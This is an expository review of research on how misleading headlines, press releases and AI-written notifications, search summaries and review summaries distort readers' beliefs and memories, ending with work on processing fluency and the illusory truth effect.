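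Claims that few people read past the headline are common, but the two sources discussed here don't give the share of readers who stop there. In *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, Carcioppolo and colleagues cite Dor (2003) for the statement that most readers spend more time on headlines than on full articles. Time spent doesn't show how many people stop at the headline. Rony cites Gabielkov and colleagues, who found that most links shared on Twitter got no clicks. Because they counted links rather than readers, a link that three followers ignored counts as much as one that thousands opened. A click doesn't show that anyone read the article, either.

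### When people do read the article

*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) used headlines that were misleading without being false to test whether people correct a bad headline as soon as they read the text below it. If they did, only those who stopped reading early would come away with the wrong idea.

In Experiment 1, described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. Each story reported a slight recent rise within a much larger long-term fall. Half the students saw an accurate headline that gave the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and half saw a misleading one that picked out the recent rise, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". On a quiz about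 the stories, students who saw the accurate headline averaged 58% and those who saw the misleading one averaged 46%, although both groups had read about both trends.

Opinion pieces produced a different result. According to Big Think, these articles set a statement from a credible body against one from an invented campaigner, for example on genetically modified (GM) food. The same text ran under either "GM foods are Safe" or "GM Foods may Pose Long-term Health Risks". The headline did not affect what readers remembered, but it did sway their opinion of GM food, and a similar pair of headlines swayed their views on fluoride in drinking water. Someone can therefore remember an article accurately and still come away with the headline's conclusion. The more misleading GM headline was hedged with "may", but it still gave the weaker side of the argument the most prominent place on the page.

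In Experiment 2, 47 other students read made-up crime reports, each with a photograph of one person involved, such as the victim, the culprit or the prosecutor. The headline and opening paragraph were sometimes about someone other than the person pictured. When they were about the culprit, students rated the faces of victims and prosecutors more negatively, an effect that did not require any false sentence in the report.

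Ecker and colleagues explain the results in two ways. A headline steers readers towards one interpretation of the text, and readers then struggle to update their memory when the text points elsewhere. Fast Company, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *This Headline Is Trying to Manipulate You, And It’s Working*, adds that people can make the effort to correct a false impression once they recognise the need, but a merely misleading headline may not alert them to it. If that is right, readers should find it easier to correct the impression left by a headline that flatly contradicts its article than by one that changes "may" to "does". Certainty distortion would then be among the harder errors for readers to catch, because the headline and text differ only in how much certainty they express.

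These were small experiments on students at one university, and related studies have had mixed results. Carcioppolo and colleagues compared accurate headlines with exaggerated ones and with questions such as "Does green tea extract cause liver damage?" According to the summary in *Framing the News* (Smoak, Barideaux and Christ, 2026), readers of the accurate headlines recognised and understood more, and correct information in the article did not make up for an exaggerated or question headline. A question sounds uncertain but, unlike a hedge, doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is.

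Smoak and colleagues tested headlines that agreed with their articles on the facts but could differ from them in emotional tone. The headline's tone did not significantly change readers' impressions of the article. A mismatch in tone affected comprehension in one sample but not in another. Participants had to spend at least three minutes on a text of just over 220 words, which is more attention than most news gets.

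*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of studies in which people judged whether news was true, found that they erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. This *scepticism bias* was 0.23 on a standardised scale when people saw headlines alone. It was 0.22 higher when a picture came with the headline, and 0.33 higher with a picture and the article's opening lines. People's ability to tell true news from false did not differ detectably between these formats. These comparisons are between different studies, which may differ in other ways too. Participants also knew they were judging truth, and they had to choose between two categories, neither of which fits a true finding stated too firmly.

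Small distortions can still matter when many people see them. In *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, Walsh reports Jennifer Allen's finding that slightly misleading or provocative headlines from mainstream outlets slowed Covid-19 vaccination in the United States more than fake news did.

### How findings harden into headlines

Human editors strengthen scientific claims too, even when they write for doctors. In *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018) examined a random sample of 176 reports from the news section of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the official journal of the German Medical Association. They graded the wording of each headline, the text below it and the conclusion of the original study. The table shows how many fell into each grade.

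| Wording | Headline | News text | Study's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Association ("linked to") | 6 | 25 | 64 |
| Conditional ("may", "could") | 17 | 43 | 32 |
| "Can" | 8 | 28 | 8 |
| Plain cause (no modal verb) | 137 | 76 | 72 |

The headline was stronger than the study's conclusion in 80 cases (45%) and weaker in 9. Of the 64 studies that reported only an association, 47 (73%) received a headline that asserted a cause. For example, one study of Chinese adults found that eating more fruit "was associated with" lower risks of heart disease. The headline stated that fresh fruit prevents cardiovascular disease and death, although the report itself expressed doubt that the fruit alone was responsible.

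Of the 137 headlines that plainly stated a cause, 65 appeared above a text with more cautious wording. Ecker's results suggest that reading the text would not fully correct the impression left by the headline. Of the 137 headlines, 52 concerned randomised controlled trials, the kind of study best suited to showing causes. The other 85 concerned designs such as cohort studies, which follow groups of people without assigning treatments. Buhse and colleagues did not test how doctors understood the headlines, and doctors may discount them more than the public does.

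### Which causal phrases readers tell apart

Grades like these and science-writing guides are both based on the assumption that each step up the scale means something to readers. In *How much are readers misled by headlines that imply correlational findings*, Fradera (2017) contrasts the headline that reading his blog "is associated with higher intelligence" with the headline that it "might increase your intelligence". Under the guides, changing the first to the second is an exaggeration, because a correlation cannot show causation.

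*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which readers separated plain causal statements, "can" statements and a third, more moderate group. Readers did not consistently distinguish between phrases within the moderate group, such as "may cause" and "is linked to". The table shows the three groups with examples from *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), which used the same groups to decide which wording suits which evidence.

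| Phrase | Example | How readers take it | Evidence it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cause | "drinking wine increases cancer risk" | Most causal | Experiments |
| "Can" | "drinking wine can increase cancer risk" | Next most causal | Experiments |
| "May", "might", "could" | "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" | Moderate | Correlations |
| "Linked to", "associated with" | "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer risk" | Moderate, much the same as "may" | Correlations |

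"Can" is a weak hedge. Writing that wine can cause an effect still means that wine has the power to cause it, even if not every time. "May" leaves open whether there is any effect at all. An editor who softens "causes" to "can cause" for a correlational study therefore hasn't fixed the main problem, which is that the wording is still causal.

Readers treat "is linked to" and "may cause" alike, so changing the first into the second probably alters beliefs less than the guides fear. It also means that "linked to" does not reliably tell readers that the cause is unknown. Even if headlines are sorted into only two groups, strong ("causes" and "can cause") and cautious ("may cause" and "linked to"), 69 of the 176 headlines in Buhse's counts (39%) turned a cautious conclusion into a strong claim, and these make up most of the exaggeration.

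### Press releases and the news

Some of the exaggeration in health news starts in press releases. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared health-related press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them, looking for stronger advice, stronger causal claims, and claims about humans based on research on animals or cells. A third or more of the releases contained such exaggerations, and news stories tended to repeat them.

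Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. Among releases about correlational research, 27% made a stronger causal claim than the journal article did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 82% of the news stories did too, compared with 16% when it did not. For animal research, the figures were 72% and 9%.

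Exaggerated advice did not follow the pattern. It appeared in 49% of news stories when the release had exaggerated the advice and in 60% when it had not. The researchers attribute this partly to their definition of exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to lower disease risk and a press officer adds a warning not to overindulge, the warning counts as exaggerated advice because it was not in the journal article.

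The link for causal claims is strong, but it does not prove that the releases made journalists exaggerate. Press officers and journalists may overstate the same finding for the same reasons. To separate the two explanations, Adams and her colleagues next changed the releases while leaving the findings alone.

### The trial of 312 press releases

Nine British press offices sent researchers their health-related releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, using "may" or "linked to" for correlational studies and "can" or plain causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement of what the study design could show, for example that an observational study cannot establish that wine causes cancer. The third group received both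 kinds of suggestion, and the control group received only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Coders who did not know which group each release was in then graded 2,257 news stories.

The team analysed the results in two ways. The *intention-to-treat* analysis compares the groups as randomised, whether or not the press office took the advice. The *as-treated* analysis compares releases by their final wording, regardless of group. The figures are percentages of news items.

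| News outcome | Advice given vs not (as randomised) | Wording present in release vs not (as released) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56 vs 52 | 60 vs 32 |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62 vs 60 | 67 vs 39 |
| Story states what the design can show | 15 vs 10 | 20 vs under 1 |

Only the randomised comparison supports a causal claim, because chance decided which releases received advice, so the groups should not differ in anything else that matters. Nobody randomised the wording that press offices finally published. A careful scientist might insist on a modest press release and also give modest interviews, and both could make the news match the evidence. The researchers reply that the mechanism is known, since journalists read press releases. That makes some effect very likely, but it doesn't show how much of the 28-point gap between headlines is due to the release.

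The randomised gaps are small partly because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many drafts already used suitable wording before the team saw them. Among the 144 releases in the two groups that were due advice on causal wording, press offices changed only 9 headlines at the team's suggestion. About 76% of the final headlines in those groups matched the evidence, compared with 70% in the others. Even if the whole 28-point gap were causal, a 6-point difference between releases would produce a gap of less than 2 points in the news (0.06 × 28 ≈ 1.7). Press releases could therefore have a large influence even though the randomised effect is small.

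By the same arithmetic, the 4-point gap in the table is larger than the few edited headlines would explain. Almost all of it came from releases that received both kinds of advice, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group. With wording advice alone, the figure was 49%. The trial was too small to test these combinations properly. It provides some randomised evidence that editing press releases improves headlines, but not that changing the verb is enough.

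The evidence is clearer for explicit statements about the limits of a study's design. News stories almost never included one unless the press release did, so journalists probably took these statements from the releases. Even so, about 80% of stories left the statement out when the release contained it.

### Does caution put readers off?

In the randomised comparison, advice on accurate wording did not significantly reduce news coverage. Coverage was 55% whether or not the team had advised on a release's causal wording. For the explicit statements, it was 53% with advice and 56% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Releases that contained such a statement were covered more often than the rest (66% against 52%), but this is an as-treated comparison, and stronger studies may have been more likely both to include the statement and to attract coverage.

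Wording advice did not detectably reduce news coverage, but the range of uncertainty around the 55% means it could have lowered coverage to about 46% or raised it to about 61%. In the British studies, exaggeration did not reliably increase coverage. Bratton's team found news stories for 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 56% of the others. A Dutch study by Schat and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, but the lower end of the interval was 1.02, so the advantage may be very small.

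In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott and colleagues (2019) tested readers rather than journalists. Readers of stories with caveats rated the researchers as less confident, as they should, and were no less interested.

Rony randomly assigned 399 people to see either misleading headlines or versions he had corrected by adding uncertainty, restoring context or removing emotional language. One original headline said scientists "believe they've detected" a radio signal from an alien planet, and Rony added "pending confirmation". Participants who saw headlines with added uncertainty correctly answered an average of 2.03 out of 3 questions about their meaning, compared with 0.78 for those who saw the originals. Participants were no less willing to engage with the corrected headlines and rated them about as credible as the originals.

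The comprehension gain is probably inflated. Rony chose questions that he expected readers of the two versions to answer differently, and after a pretest he reworded three pairs of headlines, partly because the corrections had not helped enough. The experiment shows that readers can pick up a qualification in a headline, but not how often they would misunderstand ordinary headlines without one. The result on interest is less affected by this problem, but each group had only about 65 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of interest.

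### What carries over to machine-written headlines

If Ecker is right that a headline shapes how readers take in the rest of an article, then a model-written headline that uses "is" where the article uses "may" should mislead them much as an editor's would. That may change if readers know that a machine wrote the headline, because an "AI-generated" label can itself affect belief.

The news chain also resembles products that pass text from one model to another. A journalist works from the press release, and a sub-editor then writes the headline, one step further from the evidence. Caution missing at the start is rarely added later. Careful source text therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee a careful result, since the models that rewrote findings as news changed the certainty of even careful sentences.

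The ranking of causal phrases suggests that an automatic check should look for changes from "may" to "can", which matter more to readers than changes from "is linked to" to "may cause". A checker that only counted hedges might miss them, because it might count "can" as a hedge too. Language models could do part of the checking. Rony had six journalists assess models' explanations of why headlines were misleading, and the models did worse on headlines that human annotators had disagreed about. Small changes in certainty will often be among these harder cases, judging by how weakly annotators agreed about them in Belem's experiments.

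None of these reader experiments tested whether machine-written headlines distort belief. Ecker's team wrote its headlines for the experiment, and Rony edited his by hand. The studies described here mostly measured recall, inference, comprehension or how causal a phrase sounds, which can show that a headline misled people but not whether their confidence matched the evidence. A next experiment could keep an article fixed, place different models' headlines above it and ask readers how likely the main claim is to be true. Newsrooms and technology companies could also repeat the press-release trial with a headline-writing model, randomly assigning its instructions and measuring the wording and the clicks.

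## What happens when a notification or search summary is all that people read?

The students in Ecker's experiments had the whole article, and the headline still shaped what they took from it. Someone glancing at a lock screen sees only a line of text, and someone who stops at the summary above a page of search results reads only a paragraph, though the sources are a click away. Software now writes many of these notifications and summaries, and the best-documented failure is an iPhone feature that Apple released in late 2024.

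### Apple's news notifications

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on Apple's newer devices, can replace a group of notifications from one app with a short summary. Apple promoted this as a way to reduce interruptions. On 21 November 2024, a summary of three New York Times alerts began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at the investigative outlet ProPublica drew attention to the mistake with a screenshot, which the BBC could not independently verify.

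The BBC's own complaint came in December, the week the feature reached the UK. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* describes a notification under the broadcaster's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, arrested after the murder of insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem and said that audiences must be able to trust anything published in its name, "and that includes notifications". Apple declined to comment. An icon marked summarised notifications and users could report bad ones, but Apple did not reveal how many reports it received.

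Apple later said that an update would make it clearer when its software had written a notification. In January 2025 it turned the summaries off for news and entertainment apps, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* explains. Summaries for other apps remained but now appeared in italics. Apple also added a warning to the settings page that the feature was a test version and could make errors, and it let users turn summaries off for individual apps from the lock screen. News summaries returned in autumn 2025 with iOS 26, in italics and with a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning.

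Italics show that software wrote a line but not which lines are doubtful. Every summary gets the same typeface, so the italics resemble the blanket disclaimer in the example of 100 claims. A later section covers how well such warnings work.

The errors and the company's response to them are documented, but nobody measured how many people saw the Mangione alert, how many believed it, or for how long.

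### Why a merged alert goes wrong

An editor cuts an article down to a headline for a news alert, and the phone's model then shortens that headline and combines it with others. The New York Times notification covered three stories in 11 words and used two of those words for the Netanyahu story. The BBC notification covered three stories in 19 words. At that length, a qualifier such as "reportedly" or "according to prosecutors" takes up a large part of the space for its story.

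Limited space doesn't fully explain these errors, though, because the missing pieces were small. "Netanyahu arrest warrant" is only one word longer than "Netanyahu arrested". Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes another summary, about a "vaccine lawyer" who was helping to pick health officials. The story was about an anti-vaccine lawyer, so adding "anti-" would have fixed it. In all these cases the summary kept the name and the event but dropped the part that limited them, much as the councillor's warning was lost in the relay experiment while the city's name remained.

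The model also has little context. Headline writers assume that readers are following the story, and a program that sees only the alert cannot check the article to find out what a clipped phrase means. According to Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, Apple's summaries came from its own model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on the phone. He concluded that giving headlines to a language model without human review is irresponsible. A larger model would probably make fewer plain factual mistakes, but Belem's tests suggest that it may still drop hedges.

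Merging stories into one notification may also make a false one more believable. The other two stories in the BBC notification, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so a reader who recognised them had some reason to believe the third.

These errors attracted attention because they were dramatic and easy to disprove. The same is true of the Google search summaries that, in May 2024, suggested non-toxic glue for making cheese stick to pizza and reported that geologists recommend eating a rock a day. An alert that turns "may resume on Monday" into "resumes Monday" would attract no complaint, particularly if the ferry did run. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how often alerts distort certainty, though a better one to how often they are outright false.

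### A one-sided summary among balanced search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how a search summary affects people who can also see the other results. In April 2025, they recruited 2,004 American adults, matching the population's mix of ages, sexes and political affiliations. Each participant browsed one mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order. Four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral.

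About a fifth of the participants, the control group, saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word "AI Overview", either at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written each overview from the same 12 results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The overviews therefore contained no facts that the control group lacked.

Participants then rated their attitude to the topic, their intention to act (for example, to drink raw milk) and their support for a related policy, all on six-point scales. The table shows how far the average moved towards the summary's position. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

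| Outcome | Benefit summary vs none | Harm summary vs none | Benefit summary, top vs middle | Harm summary, top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38* | 0.40* | 0.15 | 0.26* |
| Intention | 0.15 | 0.35* | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Policy support | 0.06 | 0.34* | −0.03 | 0.10 |

The presence of a summary had a significant effect on all three outcomes. Xu and colleagues measured its size with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the remaining variation in answers that a factor accounts for. It was 0.052 for attitudes, 0.018 for intentions and 0.017 for policy support. Placing the summary at the top rather than in the middle had a significant effect only on attitudes (0.004).

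These figures make position look about 13 times less important than presence, which exaggerates the gap because the test for presence also includes the difference between people who read about benefits and people who read about harms. Those two groups ended up about 0.77 points apart. Moving a summary to the top added 0.15 to 0.26 points, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 from having a summary at all. Even a summary in the middle of the page must have shifted attitudes by around 0.3 points, so moving a search summary down the page would weaken its effect but not remove it.

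The table also qualifies the paper's main claim. Harm summaries changed all three outcomes, but benefit summaries significantly changed only attitudes. The direct comparison between the two kinds was not significant, so it is unclear whether harm summaries are more persuasive. Participants found harm summaries more useful but trusted both kinds about equally.

Benefit summaries most influenced people who knew little about the topic and people who trusted AI in general. Their effect on attitudes shrank by 0.19 for each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale and grew by 0.25 for each extra point of trust. The effect of harm summaries on attitudes did not detectably depend on familiarity or trust, although trust strengthened their effect on intentions and policy support. The researchers asked about familiarity after people had seen the page, to avoid drawing attention to the topic beforehand,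 so the page may have influenced the answers.

It is less clear how much of this applies to real search summaries. The researchers deliberately used one-sided summaries, while a real one might mention both benefits and harms. The experiment shows how far a slanted summary can move people, but not how slanted summaries usually are. It is also unclear why the summaries had this effect. A summary repeats points from the results below it, so participants read the favoured side twice, and a paragraph by a human writer might have worked just as well. The researchers did not test this. Longer reading is unlikely to explain the effect, because people spent about the same time on the page with or without a summary.

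An attitude on a scale from "bad" to "good" has no correct value either. A harm summary about raw milk probably moved people towards the medical evidence and a benefit summary away from it, but the main analysis counts both as persuasion. The participants could also read the rest of the page. Someone who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with, and might move further.

### Product reviews, before and after

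Shops use the same format. Since 2023, Amazon has shown some shoppers a paragraph that begins "Customers say" and summarizes a product's reviews. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego report that people were "32% more likely to purchase" a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

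UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of them for products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The paper's abstract understates this result because its figure is the 32-point difference, while summary readers were about 60% more likely to say they would buy. The participants did not actually buy anything.

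The more important limit is that the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the review's tone, for example from negative to positive. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* specifies that the high figure was for positive summaries. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a summary's tone, which is unsurprising, and that a model's rewriting can change the tone enough to affect their response.

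Across all the models and texts, the summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks the changes down by direction for four small or old models. GPT-4o mini classified 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews, and then their summaries, as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows the total shifts in each direction as percentages of all the summaries.

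| Model | More positive than the review | Less positive than the review | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6 | 7.3 | 14.9 |
| Phi-3 mini | 10.7 | 23.8 | 34.5 |

Three of the models made reviews more positive about as often as they made them more negative, and Phi-3 mini made them more negative more than twice as often as more positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Only 1.4 to 2.2% of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one, as in the example UC San Diego gives from the purchase experiment. If these rates are typical, AI summaries will not raise sales across a whole shop by anything like 32 points, and might lower them slightly. The final paper covers more models, so its balance between positive and negative changes could differ.

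Some of these changes in sentiment may not be mistakes. In one example, a tablet owner praises the price, apps and speed, complains about storage and battery life, and ends by returning the tablet. The classifier rated the review neutral and GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary negative. The summary omits that the owner "still really enjoy[s]" the tablet most of the time, but a shopper who learned that the owner had returned it would know the owner's overall judgment.

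Live Science's coverage of the study contains a more serious error. The models also checked whether news stories were true, and failed about 60% of the time on events after their training ended. The article applied this figure to questions about product reviews, which would suggest that most answers to shoppers are false.

### Which text comes first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also studied Amazon's summaries in *First Impressions*, but showed people both the summary and the reviews. Their 278 participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product after seeing its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or the user reviews, and again after seeing the other. The researchers varied whether each text was positive or negative. To make a negative summary of a well-liked product, they kept the structure of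 the real one and reversed its judgements, so a fast autofocus became a slow one.

Both the summaries and the reviews changed people's opinions, and negative summaries changed them more than positive ones. The researchers had predicted that summaries would outweigh reviews, but when the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. Reading order mattered most. A summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

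The summary therefore has the most influence where it normally appears, above the reviews. Readers misled by it can recover, at least in part, only if they go on to read the reviews.

Wang and colleagues found a strong effect of order, and Xu and colleagues found a modest effect of position, but the two studies controlled different things. Wang's participants had to read one text before they saw the other. Xu's participants saw the whole page at once and could start anywhere, so some may have read a summary in the middle first.

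Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summary had shifted their judgement more. If people underestimate how much a summary changed their opinion, asking them whether they rely on summaries will understate their reliance. The common advice to treat summaries with care would then also be less effective, since a person who thinks a summary had no effect has no reason to correct for it.

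### The collision that the summaries left out

In the experiments so far, people formed an opinion on something they had only read about. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno studied people who had watched an event themselves. The study used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The road sign is a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other.

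The team first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, five times per model for each clip. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The summaries omitted an average of 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added things that were not in the video, such as extra vehicles. Unlike a lock-screen notification, these summaries had enough room to mention the collision. However, two short animations, one prompt and 20 outputs are too small a test to establish a general error rate for video summaries, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is an old, lightweight model.

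In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. The summary was either accurate or misleading about the sign. Participants then answered 12 questions with two options each. Among the 328 who passed the attention checks, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary identified the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. They still remembered other details, and 96.6% correctly answered whether it was day or night.

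The design follows the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's classic experiments of the 1970s, which also switched a stop sign for a yield sign. In her studies, misleading information did more damage when people received it just before the test than just after the event. Sim's participants read the summary in the same session as the test, which is close to the more damaging arrangement. Someone who read a faulty summary right after an event and gave a statement days later might be less affected.

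The study tested viewers on a different error from the one the models made most often, which was omitting the collision. The researchers created the misleading summaries by editing AI-written ones so that viewers who saw a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. Few viewers seem likely to forget the collision because a summary left it out, though they might leave it out of a report they drafted from the summary.

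It is also unclear whether the summary changed people's memories or just answered a question that they couldn't answer themselves. If each participant either remembered the sign, followed the summary, or guessed, the gap between the two groups means that 38.8% followed the summary. The remaining figures then imply that about 28% remembered and 33% guessed. This model fits both results exactly, though real memories are less tidy. Those who followed the summary may have lost a real memory, or they may never have noticed the sign and sensibly relied on the only information they had. A police officer in the first situation would have lost evidence, while one in the second would have picked up a second-hand belief and might report it as an observation.

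Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neither this label nor participants' trust in AI affected how often they accepted the error. In Xu's study, by contrast, trust did affect how much a summary swayed people. Perhaps trust matters when people decide whether to accept an argument, but not when they confuse a sign they read about with one they saw in a video. Neither study tested this explanation.

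Many offices and some police forces rely on a human reader to catch a model's mistakes. Sim and colleagues point out that the reader's memory may not be independent of the text they are checking. As a precaution, witnesses could write down what they saw before reading a summary of it, which would preserve a record of their original memory whichever explanation is right.

### How sure were the readers?

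The table sets out what each experiment asked of its participants.

| Experiment | Text | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Search summary | Attitude, intention, policy support |
| Alessa and colleagues | Summary of a product review | Stated purchase decision |
| Wang and colleagues | Summary of many reviews | Attitude, purchase intention |
| Sim and colleagues | Summary of a video they had seen | Memory |

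These outcomes measure neither behavior nor certainty. A person who rates raw milk 4 out of 6 may be sure that it is mildly good for them, or may have no idea and be choosing a point near the middle. A viewer who picks the yield sign may be certain or guessing. On the simple model above, a third of Sim's participants were guessing and would have reported about 50% confidence if asked. If the people who followed a misleading summary had reported 55%, the summary would have done little harm to their calibration, whereas 95% would mean it had made them confident that they saw a sign that was not there.

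An earlier experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did measure confidence. According to PsyPost, participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, then read an AI summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. The summaries and chatbots were either honest or mixed false details with true ones. Each of the five conditions had 36 people. Deccan Herald quotes the researcher Pat Pataranutaporn as saying that people who received misleading summaries or chats retained less of the real information and were less confident in the true information they recalled.

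A false detail can therefore damage belief in the true ones around it, leaving readers worse at telling true details from false ones. However, the study had only 12 people for each article in each condition, too few to establish much about the size of the effect.

### What a summary replaces

How much damage a poor summary does depends on what its reader would otherwise have read. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 58% of them ran at least one Google search that returned an AI summary. Summaries appeared on about 18% of all searches. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of the visits that had one. Google is more likely to show a summary for some kinds of question than others, so the summaries may not have caused the whole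 difference in clicks. Both the number of summaries and people's habits have probably changed since the study.

Unlike the experiments, these figures record what people did. They suggest that reading only the summary is common. But most searches without a summary also ended without a click. Those searchers had only the short extracts under each link, and a good summary may be an improvement for them.

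According to a 1980 study by Reder and Anderson, cited by Xu and colleagues, people remember and learn more from summaries than from full texts, and are better at applying what they learned to related subjects. A summary leaves out details that compete for attention. This is a danger when an omitted detail is a limit on the claim, because readers will remember the main point better and the limit not at all. An experiment that scored only the main points would miss this loss.

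On social media, a summary often replaces a long thread of comments. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to see polarised threads as balanced. Texts in the relay experiment lost opposing views in a similar way. Govers and colleagues also tried displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed, which the summaries had left out. This gave readers a truer picture of the thread but also made them more likely to conform to the majority.

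People don't ask for notifications, and without a news alert they would often see no news at all. Someone who would never have opened the article learns something from an accurate alert, even one that sounds a little too sure, but is misinformed by a false one such as "Netanyahu arrested". A search summary, by contrast, can replace a source the reader was going to check. The traveller waiting for the ferry would have looked up the operator's notice if the phone had not given them an answer.

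## Why does smooth, well-presented text seem truer?

In the examples so far, AI-written text misled readers by changing the content, such as by dropping a hedge or leaving out a collision. Presentation can also change what readers believe when the content stays the same, because some texts are easier to take in than others.

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader processes a sentence. Clear type, familiar phrasing or having seen the sentence before can increase this ease. Readers feel it but rarely notice its cause, and they take it as a sign that the claim is more likely to be true. Ease can be a useful sign because it accompanies coherence, agreement with one's own knowledge and social consensus, as a reviewer notes in the *Peer Review File* of a 2026 meta-analysis. It misleads readers when it comes from something irrelevant to the claim's truth, such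 as a clear font.

### Clear type

If this account is right, the colour of a sentence should affect whether people believe it. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements that placed a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the others at chance level.

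The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. Later work found a larger effect when a readable statement suddenly followed several faint ones. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies based on that work. Participants read high-contrast statements faster, but neither the contrast nor the sudden switch changed how true the statements seemed. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

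The wording of a text may matter more than its colour. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 40 articles, includes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than versions that did not rhyme. Rhyme is closer than colour to what a language model adds when it smooths a text, and smoother prose might partly explain why readers found the relayed texts about sweeteners more credible.

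### Repetition

A sentence is also easier to process the second time. People tend to rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then judge the truth of a list that mixes these statements with new ones.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. At that size, if one group rated only repeated statements and another only new ones, a random member of the first group would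 give a higher rating than a random member of the second about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The effect appears in five-year-olds and eighty-year-olds, and with trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims. It persists when experimenters pay people for accuracy, and even when people know enough to reject the claim. It is unreliable for extremely implausible statements and for headlines phrased as questions. The average effect size is 0.37, but it varies a good deal between studies.

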